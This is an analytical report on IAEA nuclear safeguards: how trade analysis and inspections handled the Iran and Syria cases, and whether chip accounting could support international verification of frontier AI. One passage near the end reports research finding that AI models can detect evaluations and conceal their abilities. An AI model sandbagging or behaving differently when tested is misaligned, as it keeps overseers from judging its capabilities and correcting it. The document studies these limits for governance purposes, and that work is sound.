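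In November 2004, the IAEA set up a Nuclear Trade Analysis Unit in its Department of Safeguards to bring together all information about procurement networks. The European safeguards research association's bulletin, ESARDA (2008), records that the IAEA widened the unit's mandate in 2007 and renamed it the Nuclear Trade and Technology Analysis Unit. Its staff investigated known networks, looked for unknown ones, and advised the groups that evaluate individual states.

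They also kept a permanent record of secret procurement. This is useful because a middleman can close one company and open another under a new name. An analyst may recognise a telephone number or an unusual specification from years before, but only if somebody has kept the earlier enquiry.

The unit also shared its methods with other staff. Since 2008 the IAEA and the US Department of Energy have run a workshop on export and import data, and Chatelus, Hushbeck and colleagues report that more than 150 safeguards staff had attended by 2014. Baute and Ardhammar, who both worked for the IAEA, credit trade analysis with strengthening safeguards for more than a decade in *Responding to verification challenges caused by increasing nuclear-related trade* (2018). They cite about 90 reports that the analysts sent to state evaluation groups in 2017, roughly one for every two states with a safeguards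 agreement. This number measures the analysts' output but not their success.

### What trade analysts do now

An IAEA trade analyst often starts the day by asking whether a country has traded any goods relevant to safeguards, according to Mead's *A day in the life of an IAEA nuclear trade analyst*. The analyst consults the state's declarations, industry websites and trade databases. The analyst can also learn what equipment and training a state has received through the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, which helps states with civilian projects.

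Analysts regularly monitor trade in uranium and reactor parts. They look at mass spectrometers, lasers, pressure transducers and carbon fibre case by case, which makes sense because customs codes contain little information about such goods. They compare the quantities, dates, names and addresses in different records, and check whether the goods fit the state's declared nuclear activities. If a discrepancy remains, the IAEA can follow it up with the state.

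Import records can miss a state's supply of carbon fibre if the state makes its own. Marinova describes how analysts search business directories for manufacturers and then find out what each one produces, because a company listed under "precision engineering" might make dental tools or centrifuge parts.

Ardhammar, Ayache and colleagues (2021) explain in *Analyzing Information On Nuclear-Related Trade, Industrial Capabilities And Technical Assistance* that the results also help staff estimate how long each acquisition path would take. If staff learned that a firm in Calland had bought machines for winding carbon-fibre tubes, they might shorten their estimate for the enrichment path from more than five years to four. Calland would then get more attention, even if the firm used the machines only to make fishing rods.

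### The reliance on voluntary cooperation

The enquiries suppliers receive are probably the best evidence of an attempt to buy dual-use goods, but no safeguards agreement obliges states to pass them on. In 2005 the IAEA's General Conference invited states to share information on enquiries and export denials, and the Secretariat proposed that the Board ask every member state for it, still on a voluntary basis. The committee considering the proposal could not agree on any recommendations.

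The IAEA began approaching governments individually in 2006. By the end of 2007 it had contacted about 20 of them, and several were sending reports of denied exports and of enquiries that companies had left unanswered. By 2014, the IAEA was receiving around 150 reports of denied procurement enquiries a year, or about three a week worldwide.

Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group tell one another when they deny an export, so that the buyer cannot simply go to another country. In 2008 the IAEA did not receive these notices regularly, so it knew less about refused sales than the exporting states did. Some governments may have wanted to protect their companies' business or their intelligence sources.

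Companies have their own reasons to cooperate. Tarvainen notes that a firm that breaks export controls can lose its export privileges or face penalties of up to $100 million. Sales staff may also recognise a strange order for goods that are not on any control list. However, reporting a customer takes time and may lose the firm business, and a small supplier may not know that its valves have a nuclear use. The IAEA promises to treat the reports as highly confidential, which makes it easier for firms to come forward but harder for the agency to show a suspected state the evidence.

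Voluntary reporting also makes trends hard to interpret. If reports about Calland double in a year, its buyers may have become more active, or another exporting country may have joined the scheme. If the reports stop, Calland may have stopped trying to buy, or its buyers may have found suppliers in countries that don't report. Analysts can partly correct for this by comparing the same group of suppliers from year to year, but they still miss enquiries that nobody reports.

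## What the method has found, what it has missed, and what silence proves

Suppliers fail to report enquiries, papers leave things out, and a centrifuge plant can look like any other building from above. What the IAEA has found and missed since states began to accept the Additional Protocol in 1997 shows how much these gaps matter. The main questions in each case are who noticed first, what the IAEA added and how long it took. Discovery and confirmation deserve separate credit because an intelligence service may find a secret plant, but other governments may not believe it until inspectors have been there.

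### Iran, 2002 to 2003

On 14 August 2002 an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, held a press conference in Washington. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2012), the group's spokesman described two secret nuclear sites under construction, at Natanz and Arak, and said front companies were buying material and equipment for them.

Many accounts credit the exile group with discovering Natanz. The arms control specialist Jeffrey Lewis disputes this in Arms Control Wonk's *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006), citing a December 2002 article by the journalist Mark Hibbs. Hibbs reported that American analysts had suspected an enrichment plant at Natanz for about a year, based on reconnaissance images and procurement information. In mid-2002 the United States gave the IAEA the coordinates, and a few staff in Vienna began to examine commercial satellite images. The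 group also got the site's purpose wrong. Lewis points out in *NCRI Still Didn't Discover Natanz* (2007) that it called Natanz a fuel production plant, and that an analyst at a Washington research institute first publicly identified the site as a centrifuge plant in December 2002.

Lewis believes someone leaked the American findings to the group. If so, the press conference was technically an open source, but Natanz should not count as a success for open-source research. The timing is less certain. In the IAEA (2003) record of a Board meeting, the Director General dates the information to September 2002, after the press conference. On either account, the IAEA learned of Natanz from others.

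The IAEA's own work began in September 2002, when the Director General asked Iran's vice president whether the reports were true. They agreed on a visit for October, but Iran put it off until February 2003. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003) says that Iran then declared a pilot plant for about 1,000 centrifuges, with more than 100 casings installed, and a commercial plant for over 50,000.

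Keeping Natanz secret until then was probably legal, because Iran's arrangements with the IAEA required it to submit design information for a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material entered the plant. Iran agreed that February to report new plants as soon as it decided to build them.

The clear breach was much smaller, and the IAEA found it through its own enquiries. Staff had repeatedly asked another state about nuclear material it had sent to Iran. That state eventually confirmed the transfer, and Iran acknowledged importing 1.8 tonnes of uranium compounds in 1991 without reporting them. These contained about 1.3 tonnes of uranium, or 13 percent of a significant quantity of natural uranium. Iran had turned some of it into uranium metal, which none of its existing or planned reactors needed.

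Inspectors then found another clue through ordinary accounting: one small cylinder of uranium hexafluoride was lighter than Iran had declared. Iran said that 1.9 kg of the gas had leaked through faulty valves. The IAEA's experts doubted Iran's further claim that it had developed its centrifuges using simulations and no nuclear material. In October 2003 Iran admitted that it had used the missing gas to test centrifuges at the Kalaye Electric Company, a workshop in Tehran.

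The IAEA had raised Kalaye with Iran in February, based on open sources. Iran conceded that the workshop had made centrifuge parts, which its safeguards agreement did not require it to declare. The IAEA (2003) told its Board that Iran had resisted environmental sampling, arguing that only an Additional Protocol would make it compulsory, and had refused again when the agency's centrifuge experts visited in June. Iran let inspectors take samples at the workshop in August. By then, samples from Natanz had shown particles of highly enriched uranium. PBS (2003) reported that Iran blamed contaminated imported parts. Later analysis largely supported that explanation.

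The IAEA showed that Iran's account of its enrichment programme was false, although it had not discovered the programme itself. This took about eight months of visits, weighing and questions after the first trip to Natanz.

### Fordow and the older sites

Iran applied an Additional Protocol voluntarily from December 2003 until February 2006. On 21 September 2009 it told the IAEA about a second enrichment plant, which it was building inside a mountain at Fordow, near Qom. American officials said days later that their intelligence services had already found the site and that this had forced Iran to disclose it. Common Dreams (2009) disputes the second claim, because the US government acknowledged elsewhere that it did not know why Iran had disclosed the plant. The IAEA does not appear to have found Fordow independently.

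The IAEA has investigated Iran's earlier nuclear work twice. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Investigations of Iran's Nuclear Activities*, the first investigation had to close before the 2015 nuclear deal could take effect. The second began in 2018, the year Israel took a large collection of nuclear documents from an archive in Tehran.

That September, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told the United Nations that Iran had a secret atomic warehouse at Turquzabad in Tehran. Iran said it was a carpet-cleaning facility. Israel had also passed information about the warehouse to the IAEA, according to Israeli officials cited in Axios' *UN finds evidence of radioactive material in Iranian warehouse, Israeli officials say* (2019). Inspectors took samples there in February 2019 and found traces of processed uranium, according to The Algemeiner's *IAEA and US Pressure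 Iran Over Uranium Particles at ‘Atomic Warehouse’* (2020).

Inspectors made the visit under complementary access, since Iran was applying its protocol again. The IAEA (2025) reports that inspectors used the same power in 2020 at two more undeclared places, Varamin and Marivan, and found processed uranium at both. Iran had thoroughly cleared a fourth site, Lavisan-Shian.

In May 2025 the IAEA concluded that three locations in Iran belonged to an "undeclared structured nuclear programme" that ran until the early 2000s, according to Reuters' *IAEA report says Iran had secret activities with undeclared nuclear material* (2025). The Institute for Science and International Security, in its analysis of the findings, identifies the three as Lavisan-Shian, Marivan and Varamin. It adds that Iran kept material or equipment from the programme at Turquzabad from 2009 to 2018.

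In a reply the IAEA circulated, Iran alleged that sabotage had contaminated the sites. The samples alone do not rule this out, because a saboteur could plant uranium particles. But the saboteur would have had to leave similar traces at three separate places, and Iran also has to explain why it cleared locations before inspectors arrived. In June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance, citing inaccurate explanations and the clearing of sites, as Iran International's *Iran announces nuclear countermeasures after IAEA non-compliance resolution* reports.

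The particles are among the strongest evidence the IAEA has produced. They persisted for more than 15 years after most of the work had stopped, and accepting them did not require trusting any government's intelligence. However, inspectors needed a tip to know which warehouse in Tehran to sample, and the programme was long over by the time they had an answer.

### The loss of access since June 2025

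On 12 June 2025 Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to see it on 13 June, but Israel attacked that morning. Israel's strikes continued until 24 June, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June.

The IAEA (2025) told its Board that inspectors returned to many of the undamaged facilities that autumn, but Iran kept them out of the bombed ones. A second war began on 28 February 2026 and further damaged nuclear sites, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026) reports that the IAEA inspected only the Bushehr power plant in the three months before the November 2026 Board meeting.

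The IAEA still has not seen the Isfahan plant. Diplomats believe it is in a tunnel network targeted in 2025. The IAEA states in a confidential report, quoted in Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), that it does not know the plant's exact location, its status or "whether it contains nuclear material".

The stockpile is a bigger worry. The IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent when the attacks began. That contains about 264 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors had measured this material and knew where it was. Satellites can show trucks at a tunnel entrance but not what is in the containers, so the IAEA has lost the basic check on declared material as well as the search for anything undeclared.

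Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring cannot go ahead while it faces military threats (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). At the IAEA Board on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iran's legal duties continue during a conflict, but its fear of attack is understandable, and other governments may conclude that declaring a site helps an enemy target it.

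### Syria's reactor at Dair Alzour

In Syria, the IAEA arrived after the evidence had gone. Israeli aircraft destroyed a large box-shaped building at Dair Alzour, in the eastern desert, on 6 September 2007. More than seven months later, on 24 April 2008, the United States told the IAEA that the building had been a nuclear reactor. In *Statement by IAEA Director General Mohamed ElBaradei*, he deplored the delay.

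Satellite images taken before the attack showed the building. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2008), construction began between April and August 2001 and was still under way in August 2007. In those six or so years the reactor never ran, so it gave off no heat, and nothing led IAEA analysts to examine that stretch of desert. For images from the days after the bombing, they had to rely on member states, because the earliest commercial image they could get was from 24 October, when Syria had already begun levelling the site.

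Inspectors went there on 23 June 2008 and gathered several kinds of evidence:

- The pumps could supply enough cooling water for a reactor of 25 megawatts, the size the United States alleged.
- The building's dimensions suited a reactor of that type.
- Soil samples contained particles of chemically processed natural uranium.

Syria replied that the uranium must have come from the Israeli missiles. It also said the area lacked reliable electricity, although inspectors saw enough capacity to run the pumps. It refused visits to three other places that governments had linked to the site. Shortly after the IAEA asked to see them, satellite images showed landscaping and the removal of large containers.

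None of these facts was conclusive. A cooling system might serve another purpose, and the IAEA's 2008 report acknowledged that the building could have been non-nuclear. But together the facts were persuasive, and in 2011 the agency concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared (IAEA 2011 resolution on Syria). The case then stalled for more than a decade.

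The Syria case progressed again because the country's government changed. Inspectors took samples at the three related locations in 2024, and those from one site contained particles consistent with the processing of uranium ore concentrate, according to the Arms Control Association (2025). President Bashar al-Assad fell that December, and his successors granted unrestricted access. On 17 July 2026 they reported a previously unknown storage site to the IAEA. Inspectors verified about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal there, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026). Of this, 55 tonnes was in fuel rods, according to Al-Monitor (2026). Excavation at Dair Alzour also uncovered a cooling system consistent with a reactor.

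The 73 tonnes amount to about seven significant quantities of natural uranium. A working reactor of this size could have made almost one significant quantity of plutonium a year. *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Director General Grossi said the reactor was "almost completed" but nobody could judge the former government's intentions. On 9 September the Board unanimously closed the investigation, according to *UN nuclear watchdog board wraps up probe* (Liechtenstein, 2026).

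The IAEA's 2011 judgement was correct, and its analysts deserve credit for reaching it from images, a few particles and a water pump, despite the denials of the state concerned. But they had no part in the discovery, and 73 tonnes of uranium stayed hidden until a new government reported it.

### Who noticed first

| Case | Who noticed first | What the IAEA contributed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
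| Iran's 1991 uranium import | IAEA, by questioning the supplier | The discovery | About 12 years after the import |
| Natanz | US intelligence, by Hibbs's account | First visit; proof that Iran's account was false | 6 months from press conference to visit |
| Turquzabad | Israeli intelligence | Uranium particles | 5 months from Netanyahu's speech to samples |
| Dair Alzour | Israeli and US intelligence | A "very likely" finding, then confirmation | 3 years, then 15 more |
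| Libya's centrifuge programme | Western intelligence | Verification after Libya's admission | Months after the admission |
| South Korea's plutonium | IAEA, from particles | The discovery | Over 6 years from first particles to admission |
| Egypt's experiments | IAEA, from published documents | The discovery | About a year |

National intelligence services were the first to find all the large secret projects in the table. The IAEA was first in three cases that involved small amounts of material and some link to a declared laboratory or a known trade partner. This makes sense because the IAEA's method works by comparison. It can notice a discrepancy when it has accounts, a supplier's records or a room to sample, but it had nothing to compare with an unfinished reactor in the desert.

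Some caution is needed, because the IAEA rarely publishes what first made it suspicious, while governments like to announce their intelligence successes. The agency may have had more early hints than the public record shows, as it did with Libya. Also, none of the three states with large projects (Iran, Syria and Libya) had an Additional Protocol in force when others exposed them, although Iran was applying one provisionally when Israel named Turquzabad. Syria still had none in September 2026, when *Syria* (Farrey, 2026), a British statement to the Board, urged it to sign one.

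As far as is publicly known, nobody has found a secret weapons programme in a state that held the broader conclusion at the time. That could mean that the full method works, that governments planning such a programme avoid the protocol, or that a programme has gone unnoticed.

### The case for deterrence

Supporters of safeguards say discoveries are the wrong measure of success, because a government that expects inspectors to catch it may never start undeclared nuclear work. INFCIRC/153 includes deterrence, through the risk of early detection, in the purpose of safeguards.

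The best evidence for this comes from Iran. In a 2007 intelligence estimate, American agencies judged that Iran had stopped its weapons work in 2003, mainly because of international scrutiny and pressure after its undeclared nuclear activities were exposed. The IAEA later found that the structured weapons programme ended in the early 2000s, which is consistent with that date. But American forces also invaded neighbouring Iraq in 2003, and fear of being invaded next is an equally plausible motive. Iran also kept building enrichment plants, so scrutiny stopped at most part of its nuclear work.

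Farrey credits the IAEA's "enduring focus on uncovering the truth" for what the world now knows about Dair Alzour. The praise for persistence is fair, but the case is weak evidence of deterrence, because Syria built the reactor despite having a safeguards agreement.

Successful deterrence is hard to count because there is no event to record. Suppose ten governments would like a secret programme. Six decide that the risk of exposure is too high, two try and are caught, and two try and succeed. The public record would show only the two that were caught. The other eight would look like states that had never wanted a weapon. Historians sometimes learn more from archives or former officials, but a government seldom writes down that it gave up an idea because of inspectors. It may also have had other reasons, such as an alliance or a lack of money.

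### Kemp's argument about small centrifuge plants

In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that many countries could now build simple centrifuges with their own engineers and ordinary machine tools. Such a programme would need few of the imports that export controls cover, and its plant would be small enough to hide. If he is right, trade analysis and satellite images would both miss such a programme.

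A rough calculation shows why the plant is hard to see. Enrichment plants measure their effort in separative work units. Making one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium from natural uranium, with the same assumptions as in the Calland example, takes about 5,400 of them. If each centrifuge supplies 5 units a year, a plant that makes one significant quantity a year needs about 1,100 machines. At half a square metre each, including space for pipes, they would cover about 540 square metres, or two tennis courts. At 100 kilowatt-hours per unit, the plant would draw:

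5,400 × 100 kWh ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 62 kW

An ordinary supermarket can use more power than a small centrifuge plant. The reactor at Dair Alzour would have given off 25 megawatts of heat, about 400 times the power such a plant uses. If each centrifuge supplied only 1 unit of enrichment work, the plant would need five times the floor space, but it would still fit in a medium-sized warehouse.

The main reply to Kemp is that the known programmes relied on foreign suppliers. Iran and Libya bought designs and parts from the Khan network, and Iran's purchases helped make American analysts suspicious. This reply has a weakness, since a programme that bought nothing abroad is the kind least likely to become known. A better reply is that a programme needs more than a centrifuge hall. It also has to obtain about 6 tonnes of uranium, convert it to gas, and keep dozens of people quiet for years. Kemp is probably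 right about the hall, but his argument is less convincing for the whole acquisition path.

### What a clean finding is worth

These disagreements are partly about the chance that the IAEA would notice a hidden programme if there were one. If we combine that chance with a starting estimate of how likely such a programme is, we can calculate how much a clean finding should lower the estimate. All the figures below are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones.

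Let *p* be the probability, before any checking, that a state has a hidden programme, and *d* the probability that the IAEA would detect it. Assume for now that the IAEA never raises a false alarm. Take 1,000 imaginary states and set *p* at 5 percent, so 50 have a hidden programme. If *d* is 70 percent, the IAEA catches 35 of the 50 and misses 15. The other 965 states all receive a clean finding, and 15 of them do not deserve it:

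15 ÷ 965 ≈ 1.6 percent

If *d* is only 20 percent, the IAEA catches 10 and misses 40. Then 990 states receive a clean finding, and the share with a hidden programme is 40 ÷ 990, or about 4.0 percent. The general formula is:

probability of a hidden programme after a clean finding = p(1 − d) ÷ (1 − pd)

The numerator is the chance that a programme exists and the IAEA misses it, and the denominator is the chance of a clean finding for any reason. With weak detection, the clean finding lowers the estimated chance of a programme only from 5 percent to 4 percent.

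The starting estimate matters just as much:

| Starting probability | After a clean finding, d = 20% | After a clean finding, d = 70% | After a clean finding, d = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.05% |
| 5% | 4.0% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| 30% | 25.5% | 11.4% | 2.1% |

When few people suspected a state to begin with, even a weak check that finds nothing leaves little risk. But if the state had a 30 percent chance of running an undeclared programme, and the check catches 70 percent of such programmes, a clean finding still leaves a chance of about one in nine. People who already distrust a government can therefore reasonably remain worried after a clean finding.

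Deterrence lowers *p*, the probability of a hidden programme before any inspection, because fewer governments start one if they believe that detection is likely. False alarms slightly raise the chance of a hidden programme after a clean finding, because fewer of the clean findings belong to honest states. If the IAEA wrongly flagged 10 percent of honest states, then with *p* at 5 percent and *d* at 20 percent, that chance would rise from 4.0 to about 4.5 percent.

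The IAEA repeats its evaluation every year, which should help. If each year gave an independent 20 percent chance of detection, a programme would have a 33 percent chance of going undetected for five years. Five clean findings would then cut the 5 percent estimate to about 1.7 percent.

But the years are not independent if the IAEA keeps using the same sources. Suppose that half of all hidden programmes are of Kemp's kind and leave nothing for the IAEA to see, while the other half have a 40 percent chance of detection each year. The average chance of detection in the first year is still 20 percent. But after five clean years, the estimated chance that a hidden programme exists falls only to about 2.8 percent, and no number of further clean years would bring it below 2.6 percent. To get below that, the IAEA would need a new way of finding the programmes it cannot see, such as an insider's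 report or access to new places.

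## Whether AI chips can play the part of nuclear material

The IAEA may overlook a small centrifuge plant, but it knows that anyone building a bomb needs kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Proposals for an "IAEA for AI" usually treat AI chips as the equivalent of this material. The idea is that if inspectors could account for the chips, they could tell whether anyone had enough for a secret frontier project.

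In May 2023, OpenAI's founders suggested an authority modelled on the IAEA for AI systems more intelligent than people (Quartz). The idea drew wider support in 2026. In July, over a thousand employees of AI companies asked the US government to back international work on tools for pacing AI development. According to Fortune (2026), the companies wanted a neutral way to verify that a slowdown was happening. In September, Ivonne A-Baki, a candidate for UN secretary-general, said that governments should regulate AI like nuclear weapons (Lrytas, *Kandidatė į JT vadoves*, 2026).

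The current UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called in November for an international framework by 2027. In Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he asks for common methods to verify risks and independent oversight. He also names nuclear energy among the technologies that earned trust because their makers were held accountable. That comparison fits national safety regulators better than the IAEA's inspectors, whose job is to catch governments that cheat.

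Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, spoke against global control of AI in a July interview, according to RIA Novosti's *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026).

The argument for borrowing from IAEA safeguards depends on five premises:

1. Frontier AI needs a scarce physical input that inspectors can count.
2. The amount that matters stays roughly the same.
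3. The activity leaves distinctive traces.
4. Inspectors can settle doubts if they have access.
5. States will consent to the checks.

### Counting chips

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, gives one of the fullest defences of the comparison between AI chips and nuclear material. He assumes that AI will keep improving mainly through more computation, so frontier developers will need huge numbers of advanced chips. Very few firms can make these. Each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. For example, only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits, and TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors.

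An inspectorate could therefore start its accounts at a handful of factories. The IAEA's material balance carries over easily:

chips unaccounted for = opening stock + chips made or imported − chips exported or scrapped − closing stock

Suppose Calland starts the year with 200,000 chips, imports 60,000 and scraps 15,000. It should have 245,000. If inspectors find 243,000, 2,000 are missing. If these are H100s running at 40 percent of their top speed, they could reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about five months.

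In one way, chips are easier to account for than nuclear material. A plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 percent has an uncertainty of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Chips come in whole units and can carry serial numbers, so an honest owner should be able to explain every missing one.

But inspectors can learn less about misuse from a chip balance than from a nuclear material balance. If a government diverts plutonium, the store holds less than it should. A training run doesn't use up chips, so Calland could train a forbidden model on 50,000 declared chips and inspectors would still find all 50,000 in their racks afterwards. They would need to find out what the chips had been used for, which is more like checking whether someone has secretly used a declared reactor to irradiate extra uranium.

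The balance also depends on the opening stock. The IAEA needed South Africa's help to reconstruct past production, and an AI inspectorate would have to do the same work for chips sold before registration was required. Public sources may not identify the owners of about a million existing chips.

The security researchers Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn object in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that AI has no "excludable" input, meaning one that its holders can keep from everyone else. They call the nuclear regime "essentially an export cartel", which works only while its members control something others cannot get elsewhere. Chips are the nearest equivalent, but smugglers have moved large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips to China, and Chinese firms may eventually make their own.

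The smuggling is weaker evidence against chip accounting than it seems, because export controls restrict who may buy a chip but have not generally required owners to show where each chip is years later. A full accounting system might have revealed that chips were missing, though it could not have recovered them.

China's own chip production is a more serious problem for Belfield's plan. He proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that would let states import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their AI regulation. This resembles the NPT, under which states accept safeguards in exchange for access to civilian nuclear technology. The agreement would give importers a good reason to join, but a country that can make its own chips has much less to lose by staying out.

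Another objection, made in Digital Watch's *Should IAEA inspire AI governance?*, is that AI is intangible. A model with a trillion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) takes up about 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, so it fits on a portable drive. The Khan network copied centrifuge designs, but its customers still had to build the centrifuges and enrich uranium. Someone who copies a trained model has the finished product and needs far fewer chips to run it than its developers needed to train it. Counting chips could therefore help control who trains frontier models, but would do little to stop finished ones from spreading.

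### How much computation matters

The 8 kg significant quantity for plutonium is based on the physics of a bomb, which limits how far engineers can reduce the plutonium a design needs. AI developers, by contrast, keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less computation.

Suppose that the computation needed for some dangerous ability starts at 10²⁵ operations and halves every year. The rate is only an illustration. With H100s at 40 percent of their top speed, the number of chips needed to finish in about a month would fall quickly:

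| Years from now | Operations needed | Chips needed for a one-month run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 10,000 |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 2,500 |
| 4 | 6.3 × 10²³ | 630 |
| 6 | 1.6 × 10²³ | 160 |

Faster chips would reduce the figures in the last column further. A treaty that kept its limit at 10²⁵ would miss the danger after the first year, but lowering the limit would mean covering many more owners.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides verification into three tasks: stopping monitored chips from breaking the rules, ensuring that new chips go to monitored sites, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. When the threshold falls, inspectors can still monitor known chips one by one, although the cost rises. Finding hidden chips is the first task to become impractical, because a smaller site looks more like an ordinary building. Inspectors would then see only the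 chips that governments chose to show them, just as inspectors in Iraq before 1991 saw only what the government chose to show them.

If every new chip went to a monitored site, inspectors would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. A hidden stock would also lose some of its value as chips broke down, whereas plutonium lasts for thousands of years. But if the computing needed for a given AI capability fell faster than the chips failed, the stock could become more dangerous with age.

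The published treaty proposals disagree on a starting point. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which give figures: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre, and the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues.

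| Proposal | Monitoring or licensing starts at | Training banned above |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² operations | 10²⁴ operations |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | No figure | 10²⁵ operations |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
| Aguirre | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁷ operations |

The loosest ban starts at 1,000 times the level of the strictest. An equally wide disagreement about plutonium would put the significant quantity somewhere between 8 kg and 8 tonnes. At the rate used above, 1,000 H100s could reach the lowest limit in a month, while reaching the highest in that time would take a million. Scher and colleagues would also monitor groups of chips with the capacity of just 16 H100s.

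The disagreement is partly about aims. Scher and colleagues want to halt dangerous advances while keeping today's safe applications, so they need a limit below the amount of computation frontier developers already use. Other thresholds are meant only to identify the largest projects. Belfield says the threshold of 10²⁶ operations used in some regulation should rise over time so that it continues to cover only a few frontier models. A limit meant to prevent a particular danger, by contrast, has to fall as methods improve. One agreement could include both kinds, but negotiators would have to state the purpose of each.

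Horowitz and Kahn doubt that any natural threshold exists for AI. In their view, a state either has nuclear weapons or does not, and even an old, crude bomb changes its position in the world, whereas AI becomes more useful by degrees. They allow that superintelligence might one day give its creator a lasting advantage, but call the idea ambiguous and unproven.

Probably no single number separates harmless AI from dangerous AI, but laws often set limits on risks that rise gradually. A speed limit is useful even though driving at 51 km/h is hardly more dangerous than driving at 49. An AI limit would be harder to maintain because it would need regular revision, whereas a speed limit can stay the same for decades. Each revision would give governments another chance to disagree.

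Belfield acknowledges that his proposals would be "much less motivating" if bigger training runs stopped producing better models, or if developers found much more efficient methods or ways to spread training over many sites. In 2024 he projected that the largest run possible in 2030 would need tens of millions of H100-equivalents and about 5 gigawatts of power. A run that large would be very hard to hide, but a government might not need to match it if a much smaller run could already produce something dangerous.

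### The traces of a training run

The uranium particles at Iranian sites were valuable evidence because such particles are hard to remove and few ordinary activities produce them.

A training run leaves no trace as distinctive as those left by nuclear material. It draws power and gives off heat, but so does a data centre used to answer customers' questions or run weather simulations. High power use is therefore a weak indicator, in the terms of the IAEA's Physical Model. Wiping a chip's memory also leaves no residue that an inspector could sample.

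The main reply is that frontier AI projects are large. The small centrifuge plant in Kemp's argument would draw about 62 kilowatts, while 10,000 H100s in a data centre draw about 10 megawatts, roughly 160 times as much. An AI inspectorate might therefore find a big secret project more easily than the IAEA could find a small enrichment plant. But it would still need to learn what the chips were computing, and its advantage would shrink as projects needed fewer chips.

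The second reply is that AI companies keep detailed records. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) reports that companies save logs of experiments and of the jobs sent to their chips, and that most also record employees' screens and keystrokes. These records would be useful to inspectors, but the companies under inspection create and control them. South Korea told the IAEA that a fuel assembly had never been irradiated, but particles later showed that it had. An AI inspectorate would therefore need some evidence that a developer could not edit, such as tamper-resistant records made by the chips.

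States would also have to decide which uses of AI chips to forbid. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes a general dilemma in which states want to limit military competition without giving up the civilian uses of the same technology. With nuclear power, inspectors can at least look for enrichment levels that a country's reactors do not need, but a single AI training run may make a model more useful for both medical research and cyberattacks.

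### What inspectors could settle

When the IAEA doubts a state's account of its uranium, it can take a sample. The laboratory's measurement has a known margin of error, and the uranium does not behave differently when tested.

A model might conceal its abilities when tested. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, points out that recent models can detect an evaluation and adjust their behaviour, and that full access to a model's parameters and training logs does not solve the problem. Success on a test is also stronger evidence than failure. If a model designs a working cyberattack, inspectors know that it can, but if it fails, it may lack the ability or be concealing it, or the inspectors may have given it the wrong instructions or tools.

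Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, considers an AI counterpart to the IAEA unlikely and says a comprehensive ban would be "practically impossible" to verify technically (Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026)). He cites the secrecy of advanced work, the large number of users, and how quickly a dual-use technology spreads into other systems.

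His reasons are convincing for a ban on particular uses of AI, since no inspectorate could watch a billion users, but less so for a limit on frontier training, which only a few organisations can now afford. Secrecy is a problem in both cases, but governments have found ways to admit inspectors while keeping their enrichment technology secret.

Choussat and Khoja, of the Center for AI Safety in the United States, argue that low-tech inspection would be enough. Under their "whole-lab inspection", American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's AI companies. They could question staff, examine hardware, and read internal messages, code and records of chip use. To check a ban on automated AI research, for instance, they would start with the jobs using the most computation and find out what each was for.

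This avoids much of the difficulty with testing, because inspectors would check what developers did instead of trying to measure everything a model could do. An agreement that prohibits certain training runs is therefore easier to verify than one that prohibits certain capabilities. Some of the difficulty remains, since Choussat and Khoja would also have inspectors measure how much a model's capabilities had grown after further training.

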